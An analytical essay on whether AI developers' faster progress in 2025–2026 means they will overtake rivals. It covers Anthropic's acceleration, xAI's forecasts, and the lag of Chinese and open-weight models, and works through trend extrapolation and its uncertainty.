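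Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists among the missing parts how much progress came from computation, data and methods, the forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

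### The case that Anthropic had been behind

The catch-up explanation predates METR's report. In the spring of 2026, Todd looked at Claude Mythos Preview in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and noted that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI and "may have simply caught up". Naam agrees that Anthropic has accelerated but says much of the speed-up was Anthropic catching up.

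The most detailed version of the catch-up argument comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. The frontier's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but nostalgebraist points out that this was an acceleration of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up similarly that year. They sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, as public scores show. If this acceleration had a new cause that added to the earlier one, the frontier should now be improving at four times its original rate, and it isn't. So perhaps both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers, and Anthropic got it a year later.

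Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the break in METR's data, which counts against this explanation. But Epoch AI cautions that "reasoning" is a label for several changes that happened close together, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation when models answer. Anthropic may have adopted some of these early and scaled up others later. Outsiders can't confirm this because Anthropic hasn't published how much reinforcement learning it used for each model.

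METR's account does not rule out catch-up. METR says that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. It also warns that it might be overstating the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, because a return to a normal pace would then look like a speed-up.

Public ECI scores show roughly how much the baseline matters. Both rows of this table start with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and end with Claude Fable 5.1's score of 164, dated to mid-September 2026. They differ only in where the break falls.

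| Break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | 11.6 | 19.6 | 1.7 |
| 24 November 2025, the release of Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 1.3 |

Opus 4.5 raised Anthropic's best score by almost 6 points. Anthropic accelerated sharply if we count that jump as part of the new trend, but only modestly if we count it as the end of the old one. Either way, Anthropic's earlier rate was below the frontier's 15.5 points a year over much the same period, which supports METR's caution. Its later rate was only 1.1 to 1.3 times that frontier rate.

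These ratios are cruder than METR's. Each uses three scores from slightly different versions of the index and leaves out unreleased models. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long tasks than Epoch AI's, and Anthropic's models may have improved more at those.

### What would tell catching up from acceleration

A developer that is only catching up should move towards the frontier without changing how fast the frontier improves. Anthropic was 5.6 points behind OpenAI in September 2025 and about 2 points behind a year later. It gained roughly 20 points in that year, of which fewer than 4 came from closing the gap. The other 16 match OpenAI's gain.

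Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's own trend but almost exactly on the industry's. Todd reports that it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. When outsiders converted the score to Epoch AI's scale, they got about 161, which he says is probably slightly too high. The frontier's trend line since April 2024 reaches 160 on the day Anthropic announced the model.

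The same line reaches 166.5 in mid-September 2026, and the best public score that month was GPT-6 Astra's 166, so the public frontier had not accelerated by then, despite Anthropic's faster pace. This favours the view that Anthropic was only catching up, though public scores exclude any models the companies had not released.

Anthropic's progress after the gap closes is more decisive evidence. If it had been improving faster by adopting methods other companies had already developed, its slope should have flattened once it caught up. METR's data suggest the opposite. The best evidence for real acceleration comes from the three unreleased models, which finished training after Mythos Preview had reached the frontier's trend. Including them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

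They are also few, and the result depends somewhat on how one fits the trend lines. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refitted METR's chart and allowed a single jump when Mythos arrived, as a much larger model might cause. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the slope changed ten weeks later. Allowing for a one-off jump therefore shrinks the acceleration but doesn't remove it. dprkay concluded that the rate had only recently doubled, and had been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

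The refitted chart also shows a smaller case of catching up, within Anthropic. Its Opus models, which are smaller than Mythos, were rising by 34.8 points a year on AECI, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If both trends continued, Opus would soon overtake Mythos, which makes little sense for a smaller model from the same developer. dprkay suspects that the Opus models were learning from Mythos through distillation. If so, anyone who measured Anthropic's pace from the Opus line alone would mistake catching up for faster research.

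The frontier's rate of improvement can rise even if no developer has accelerated. Suppose a leader has always gained 10 points a year and a follower 15. When the follower takes the lead, the frontier's rate rises from 10 to 15, although neither company has changed pace. Todd describes the same effect in revenue. OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. A developer has shown acceleration only if its own rate rises and stays high after it takes the lead.

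### What went into the research

A company can also improve faster because it spends more on research. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but laboratories also use chips to test ideas and to run AI agents that help their researchers. *Iron Makes Iron* argues that every leading laboratory has enormously expanded these other uses since METR's baseline period.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula to work out how much this matters:

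software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. If only labour changed, it would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress, but if research computation also doubled, doubling labour would be enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy more computation for their experiments, since ideas are worth little until tested. Counting that growth cuts the share of the acceleration due to AI from 80% to less than half. This follows roughly from the exponents. When labour and computation grow in step, labour accounts for 55% of the effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

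How to split the credit depends on why Anthropic bought the extra computation. If it did so because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still indirectly responsible for the acceleration. If it did so because investors and customers had given it more money, the acceleration looks more like that of the follower in the earlier example, which gained on the leader by buying chips. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam reports, also found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up, but they did not settle AI's share.

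Hiring is another input. Of the 11 researchers dprkay counts as quoted in METR's report, two mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted a third researcher's preferred explanation, leaving public only that it was something other than AI. Figures on staff and research computation before and after October 2025 would be among the most useful in the report for an outsider trying to separate catching up from acceleration, but they are largely missing.

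If AI assistance had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, companies with similar tools should have sped up somewhat too. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and investment in the organisation.

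Google had less ground to make up than Anthropic, since its Gemini 3 Pro led the ECI in November 2025. We would therefore expect a steady rate of improvement at Google and a faster one at Anthropic if Anthropic had been catching up, but also if Google's researchers were getting less help from AI. Naam estimates that, on real research tasks inside each company, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Anthropic hasn't published a comparable figure. Google's account has since shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, reported by The News International, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

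## Does faster progress now mean overtaking later?

Some people expect the fastest-improving developer to end up in the lead, whatever the reason for its speed. Elon Musk made this case for xAI at a company meeting, in a video posted on 20 February 2026 (transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, 2026). He told his staff that a technology company's "velocity and acceleration" matter more than its position at any moment, and that whoever moves fastest in a field will lead it. He added that xAI was moving faster than any other company and said, "No one's even close."

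Musk and his colleagues gave examples of xAI's fast progress. In September 2024 OpenAI had a voice product and xAI had none, and one presenter said that xAI's was better within six months. xAI's video generation team had started without any code about six months before the meeting, and its model already topped several leaderboards. Musk forecast that xAI's coding model would be state of the art in two to three months.

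### When being faster is enough

Musk's rule holds if both companies keep their pace. A follower that is G points behind, and gains r_F points a year while the leader gains r_L, draws level after T years:

T = G / (r_F − r_L)

If a follower is 10 points behind and gains 20 points a year while the leader gains 15, it catches up in two years. If the follower is also accelerating, so that its advantage of 5 points a year grows by another 5 each year, it catches up in about 15 months.

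The rule fails if the follower is improving faster only because it is behind. In this example, both followers start 10 points back. One always improves by 5 points a year more than the leader, and the other halves the gap every year.

| Year | Gap, constant advantage | Gap, halving every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 points ahead | 1.25 |

The second follower improves faster than the leader every year but never passes it. After one year the two followers' records are identical, so nobody could tell from the scores which one would overtake the leader. A company that gains speed by copying the leader's methods should behave more like the second follower, because it runs out of methods to copy.

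### What became of xAI's forecasts

xAI had been close to the front before. When it presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, it claimed the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very advanced questions. As Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* describes the event, Musk seemed amazed at how fast the model was advancing. He called it smarter than almost all graduate students, then PhD level in everything a few minutes later, and "better than Ph.D. level" a minute after that.

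Independent measurements put Grok 4 first on one measure and near the top on others. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists METR's time horizons as 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Grok 4 held that record for 29 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5, with 2 hours 17 minutes. At 80% reliability, Grok 4 never held the record, which o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared at 20 minutes. It also never led the ECI. Epoch AI gives Grok 4 and o3 the same score, 147.1, but o3-pro, a stronger version of o3, had taken first place in June and kept it until GPT-5 came out.

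Someone applying Musk's rule that July would have overestimated xAI's later progress. xAI's public record on the ECI had risen by about 30 points a year since Grok-2. Extending that line to 17 April 2026, when xAI released Grok 4.3 Beta, gives about 170 points, far above any model of the time. Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9, less than 2 points above Grok 4 and 9 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. From Grok-2 to Grok 4.3 Beta, xAI's rate was about 14 points a year, slightly below the frontier's. The fast progress Musk described in February was real, but on this index most of it had happened more than seven months earlier.

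The coding forecast did no better. In the spring of 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk*, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right the first time around" and was rebuilding from its foundations. The company had failed to make a coding tool that could compete with OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and nine of its 11 co-founders had left. That same week, a user on X put xAI and Meta seven months behind the leaders. Musk replied that xAI would catch up within the year and then pull far ahead.

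*Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Musk said Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He also made a new forecast that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, between 10 January and 10 February 2027. Passing Opus 5.5 would not necessarily put xAI ahead, because Anthropic already sells a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2.

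xAI's engineers did take the company to the frontier in just over two years, and one failed forecast is little evidence against their ability. The problem is inferring a company's future position from its past rate of progress. Companies are also most likely to talk about the years when they progressed fastest.

### Is the lag behind closed and American models shrinking?

Chinese and open-weight models have attracted similar predictions. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end programming (building what a user sees on a web page). In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, said that the gap was collapsing exponentially,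 that it had gone from 10 months to four, and that "soon there won't be a gap at all."

His numbers match the ends of two ranges in the study NDTV was reporting, by Britain's AISI. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and of 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. A drop from 10 months to 4 compares the longest lag in the older range with the shortest in the newer one. A straight line through those two numbers, about a year apart, reaches zero around January 2027. A line through the midpoints, 8 and 5.5 months, reaches zero in mid-2028, and a line from 6 to 7 months shows the lag growing. If the gap were really shrinking exponentially, it would never reach zero.

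Others have also estimated the lag. For the September 2026 edition of its report on open-source AI, Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's time horizons. Tom's Hardware reported the results in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous scaling01 (2026) fitted lines to Chinese and American scores on the ECI.

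| Estimate | Follower | Measure | Lag | Earlier figure from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese models | Five areas | About 8 months | |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Chinese models | Overall capability | About 6 months | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | ECI | 4 months | About 3 months |
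| scaling01, July 2026 | Chinese models | ECI trend lines | About 6 months | |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Time horizons | 4.4 months | |

The estimates of the gap disagree less than they seem to. AISI and CAISI both tested the cyberattack skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and both found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI's longer estimate for GLM-5.2 covers all the subjects it tested. Epoch AI's four-month estimate depends on a generous rule for ties. Its stricter count gave six months, which is about the same as the estimates from scaling01 and CAISI's July assessment.

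The measured lag also depends slightly on whether the comparison is between countries or between open-weight and closed models. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which is Chinese but closed, scored 1.8 points higher on the ECI when it came out in May 2026 than Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model. That gap is about six weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Chinese lags should therefore be slightly shorter than open-weight ones, so this difference can't explain why CAISI reports the longest lag. CAISI's private tests are a better explanation.

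The sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took CAISI's May chart as evidence that the gap "keeps widening". CAISI wrote only that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months. Both descriptions can be right, because the gap in score can grow while the lag in months stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the day before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale. A difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better. If American models start improving faster and Chinese models follow the same path eight months later, that ratio will rise.

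Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from 3.5 months (before rounding) to four, but this increase is no more reliable, because Epoch AI used a different averaging method for each figure. AISI's two figures are the most comparable pair, since both come from its own tests of cyberattack skills, and they do show a narrower lag.

That narrowing may have stopped soon afterwards. AISI had warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In July it tested Kimi K3 with CAISI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On the simulated 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that required a working attack on a browser component, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did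 so in about 20. The open-weight models had improved a good deal in a month, but the leaders had pulled ahead by more than that. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity, from October, is consistent with this, though it is based on different tests.

DeepSeek itself estimates in its technical paper that V4 trails the best models by about three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Qian observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people constantly describe China as "catching up."

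### Working out the crossing date

Mozilla's report allows a more exact forecast, because it gives a rate for each side. On its fit, open-weight models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert the lag into doublings. Closed models make 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 doublings in 4.4 months, so open-weight models are 0.8 doublings behind.
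2. Find how fast the gap closes. Open-weight models gain 1/3.9 = 0.256 doublings a month and closed models 1/5.5 = 0.182, a difference of 0.075.
3. Divide. 0.8 / 0.075 is about 10.7 months.

Mozilla's data run to 1 September 2026, so the lines cross in late July 2027. The three steps reduce to one formula, where L is the lag, d_o the open-weight doubling time and d_c the closed one:

T = L × d_o / (d_c − d_o)

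The date depends on the small difference in the denominator, here 1.6 months. A modest error in either doubling time therefore moves the crossing a long way. These dates all keep the lag at 4.4 months:

| Open-weight doubling time | Closed doubling time | Months to crossing | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 6.0 months | 6.2 | March 2027 |
| 3.9 months | 5.5 months | 10.7 | July 2027 |
| 4.3 months | 5.5 months | 15.8 | December 2027 |
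| 4.3 months | 5.0 months | 27.0 | December 2028 |
| 3.9 months | 4.0 months | 172 | December 2040 |
| 4.4 months | 4.4 months | never | none |

Errors of about 10% in both doubling times are enough to move the crossing from March 2027 to December 2028.

The fifth row matters most, because other analyses put the frontier's doubling time at roughly four months. Mozilla may have got 5.5 months for closed models because its closed line includes the slower years before reasoning models, while its open-weight line starts later. DeepSeek's first time horizon, for instance, dates from December 2024. In that case, the open-weight models would look faster only because their record begins after the frontier had sped up. The test's ceiling could also explain the difference. Mozilla's fit has closed models completing tasks of 8 to 12 hours, although METR had already measured 12 hours for a model from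 February 2026, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable. If the test can't measure the leaders' latest gains, the closed line will be too flat.

The open-weight line is also based on few measurements. METR skips some releases, and according to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models* in the spring of 2026, its latest result for a Chinese model was from November 2025. That result was a time horizon of 58 minutes for a Moonshot Kimi K2 model, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older.

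This result agrees with Mozilla's slopes, which imply that the lag shrinks by 0.41 months every month and would have been 8.4 months in early November 2025. This is a weak check, because Mozilla may have fitted its line to that same measurement. The slopes also imply that open-weight models were almost 15 months behind in July 2024. On the ECI, Meta and Mistral, which both published open-weight models, were about five months behind the frontier's trend that month. Either the time horizon gives a very different history from the ECI, or the lag has not been falling steadily.

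Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. Even so, one of the report's chart captions reads "the gap resets every release cycle", which is a good reason to doubt a straight-line forecast. The first edition, in July 2026, did not estimate lags and reported a performance gap of 3%. Mozilla concluded then that open models were "no longer playing catch-up".

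### The same followers, several crossing dates

People have extrapolated several sets of figures, including Mozilla's, to the point where the trailing group catches up. The best test so far is Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), which measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones each month on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a line of best fit reached zero on 3 December 2026.

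Dborin, who co-founded an AI company, did not believe the date. He repeated the analysis on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. Most of the narrowing came from programming, where open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other measures, the lag had grown moderately.

The first days of December 2026 have passed, and the lines did not cross. In late November, Ahmed put Claude Fable 5.2 first on the index with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. In July, Kimi K3 had been 3 points behind Fable 5. Artificial Analysis changed the index in between, so some of the growth in the gap, from 3 points to 18, comes from its new contents.

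scaling01 ran the same kind of extrapolation on two indexes and got opposite answers:

| Forecast | Measure | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Dborin, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, open-weight and closed | 3 December 2026 |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Average of 18 Artificial Analysis measures | none |
| Calculated from Mozilla's slopes, September 2026 | Time horizons, open-weight and closed | July 2027 |
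| scaling01, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, Chinese and American | late 2027 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | ECI, Chinese and American | none |

Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on the ECI. scaling01 prefers the ECI, partly because agent tasks and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index's weight, and many developers train their models for these skills.

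scaling01 also asked the forward-looking question, when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which he estimated at 161 points. The Chinese trend line reached that level on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. So the expected wait was almost twice the measured lag, because the Chinese line rises more slowly than the American one.

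### How well do we know a slope?

Every one of these forecasts needs a rate of improvement for each side, and developers release few models from which to measure one. Suppose a developer has two scored releases a year apart, and each score is accurate to within 3 ECI points. The rate is the second score minus the first, so it contains both errors. If the errors are independent, they combine as

√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points a year

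A measured rate of 15 points a year could therefore reflect a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 19. Comparing two developers' rates uses four scores, so the uncertainty in the difference is √(4 × 3²) = 6 points a year.

A follower that is 8 points behind, the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, and seems to gain 20 points a year against the leader's 15 would catch up in 19 months (8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 years). But the 5-point yearly advantage could be anywhere from −1 to 11. At 11, the follower would catch up in nine months, and at −1 it never would. The uncertainty in the 8-point gap would widen the range further.

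The error also grows as the forecast reaches further ahead. Extending a line through the two releases for one more year doubles the second release's error and combines it with the first's, so the predicted score is uncertain by 3 × √(2² + 1²) = 6.7 points. Two years ahead, the uncertainty is almost 11 points. At the frontier's recent pace, these errors equal about five and nine months of progress, which is as long as the lags people are arguing over.

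A longer record reduces the uncertainty in a developer's rate of progress more than extra releases in the same period do. Five evenly spaced releases within one year reduce the uncertainty from 4.2 points to 3.8, while two releases two years apart reduce it to 2.1. So a developer that publishes a new model every few weeks does not give us a well-measured trend much sooner.

Acceleration, the other half of Musk's argument, is even harder to measure. Measuring it requires at least three releases. If they are six months apart, the change in rate from the first half-year to the second is uncertain by nearly 15 points a year. That is about the frontier's entire rate of progress, so we could hardly tell if a developer doubled its pace.

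These calculations may overstate the uncertainty, because errors in the index tend to shift models' scores in the same direction. If models shared half the variance of their errors, the uncertainty in a rate measured from two releases would fall from 4.2 points to 3. But the 3-point error assumed for each score is too small for recent models. Epoch AI's published range for Grok 4.3 Beta runs from 2.7 points below its score to 6.3 above.

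Kimi K3 is a real example of this effect. Before K3 had an ECI score, scaling01 estimated it at 158.3 by converting K3's result on the Artificial Analysis index. He revised the estimate to 155.5 when the first results on the ECI's own benchmarks arrived. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released in January, scored 148.4. The first estimate would mean that Moonshot had improved by 21 points a year since then and was gaining quickly on the frontier. The second would mean that it had improved by 15 points a year and was only keeping up. Yet the second estimate was well within the uncertainty range of the first.

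### How long does a lead last?

Forecasts of overtaking also assume that once a company takes the lead, it keeps it. Epoch AI measured how long each leading model has held first place on the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models have led since then, as of June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

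The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two interpretations: GPT-4 was an outlier at its release that rivals needed a year to match, and competition has become fiercer, with more frequent but smaller jumps. The scores support the second interpretation. The frontier rose by about 35 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro over 17 changes of leader, so each new leader beat the previous one by an average of about 2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in either score.

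Models lose the lead much faster than companies do. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's models held first place from June 2025 to June 2026 except for the 23 days between the releases of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Much of the turnover came from OpenAI replacing its own models, as when GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point.

That run of leads also depended on two very small differences. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, and OpenAI's model scored 0.3 points higher. In June, Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro. If both differences had gone the other way, Anthropic would have led for four weeks in the winter and again from June, even though its models were no better.

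A company that is ahead at a given time may only have the newest release. A stricter definition of overtaking would require the follower to stay ahead after the leader's next major model. Moonshot had not taken the lead in July 2026, since K3 still trailed Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, but many people treated the small gap as a lasting change. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were building newer systems that might widen the gap again. Those systems came out in September, and GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored roughly 10 points above K3's preliminary score on the ECI.

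xAI's record on time horizons in 2025 fails the stricter definition, because GPT-5 took the record within a month. Anthropic's case is harder to judge. It gained on OpenAI for a year and its Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2026, but whether it stays ahead after OpenAI's next release is not yet known.

### How far to trust the lines

The best argument for extending a trend is that the frontier has been so predictable. A straight line fitted to the ECI from April 2024 to December 2025 predicted the best public score nine months later to within a point. People who refuse to extrapolate are still making a forecast. For example, a government that assumes China will still be seven months behind next year is extending a flat trend.

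A developer's faster progress can have lasting causes, such as growth in computing power. Musk said that xAI was the first company to train on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors and would soon have the equivalent of a million. If a company's computing power is growing faster than its rivals', and it can afford to continue, there is reason to expect its models to gain on theirs, which a ranking by current scores would not show.

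Anthropic is the strongest case for the argument that faster progress now means overtaking later. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 18.1 ECI points a year, even without Mythos Preview, against 14.3 for OpenAI. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 had been 0.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, so at those rates Anthropic would have taken the lead about a month later. It was still 2 points behind on the ECI in September, but it took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in November. The projection was right that Anthropic would catch up, and its error on the date is not surprising, since a single release can add more points than the whole gap.

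One argument against predicting overtaking from current rates of progress is that the predicted date depends on a small difference between two trend lines, each fitted to a few releases by a few companies. The frontier's trend line has held up because it averages over many developers and several years. An error that hardly affects a forecast of the frontier can therefore move the predicted overtaking date by years. Choosing which developers' trends to extend also introduces bias. scaling01 notes that Moonshot and Z.ai were the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, and that looking only at the companies whose risky bets paid off makes followers seem faster than they are.

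Today's tests may fall out of use before the trend lines cross. Interconnects estimates that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months. Cloutier and colleagues found that the gap between open-weight and closed models reopened at the start of each new era, as it did when OpenAI released o1. Mozilla's figures imply a crossing almost 11 months after its data end, so by the time open-weight models match closed ones on today's tasks, testers may have moved on to tasks where open-weight models are well behind again.

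Events outside the laboratories can also change a slope. Ahmed describes how the American government tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. American developers have also made it harder to train a rival on their models' answers. The scores that Dborin and scaling01 had in the summer showed none of these changes, which affected the following months more than the slope did. scaling01's forecasts for individual companies can soon be checked. He predicted that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level on about 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on about 31 December, though his 90% ranges run into February and April 2027.
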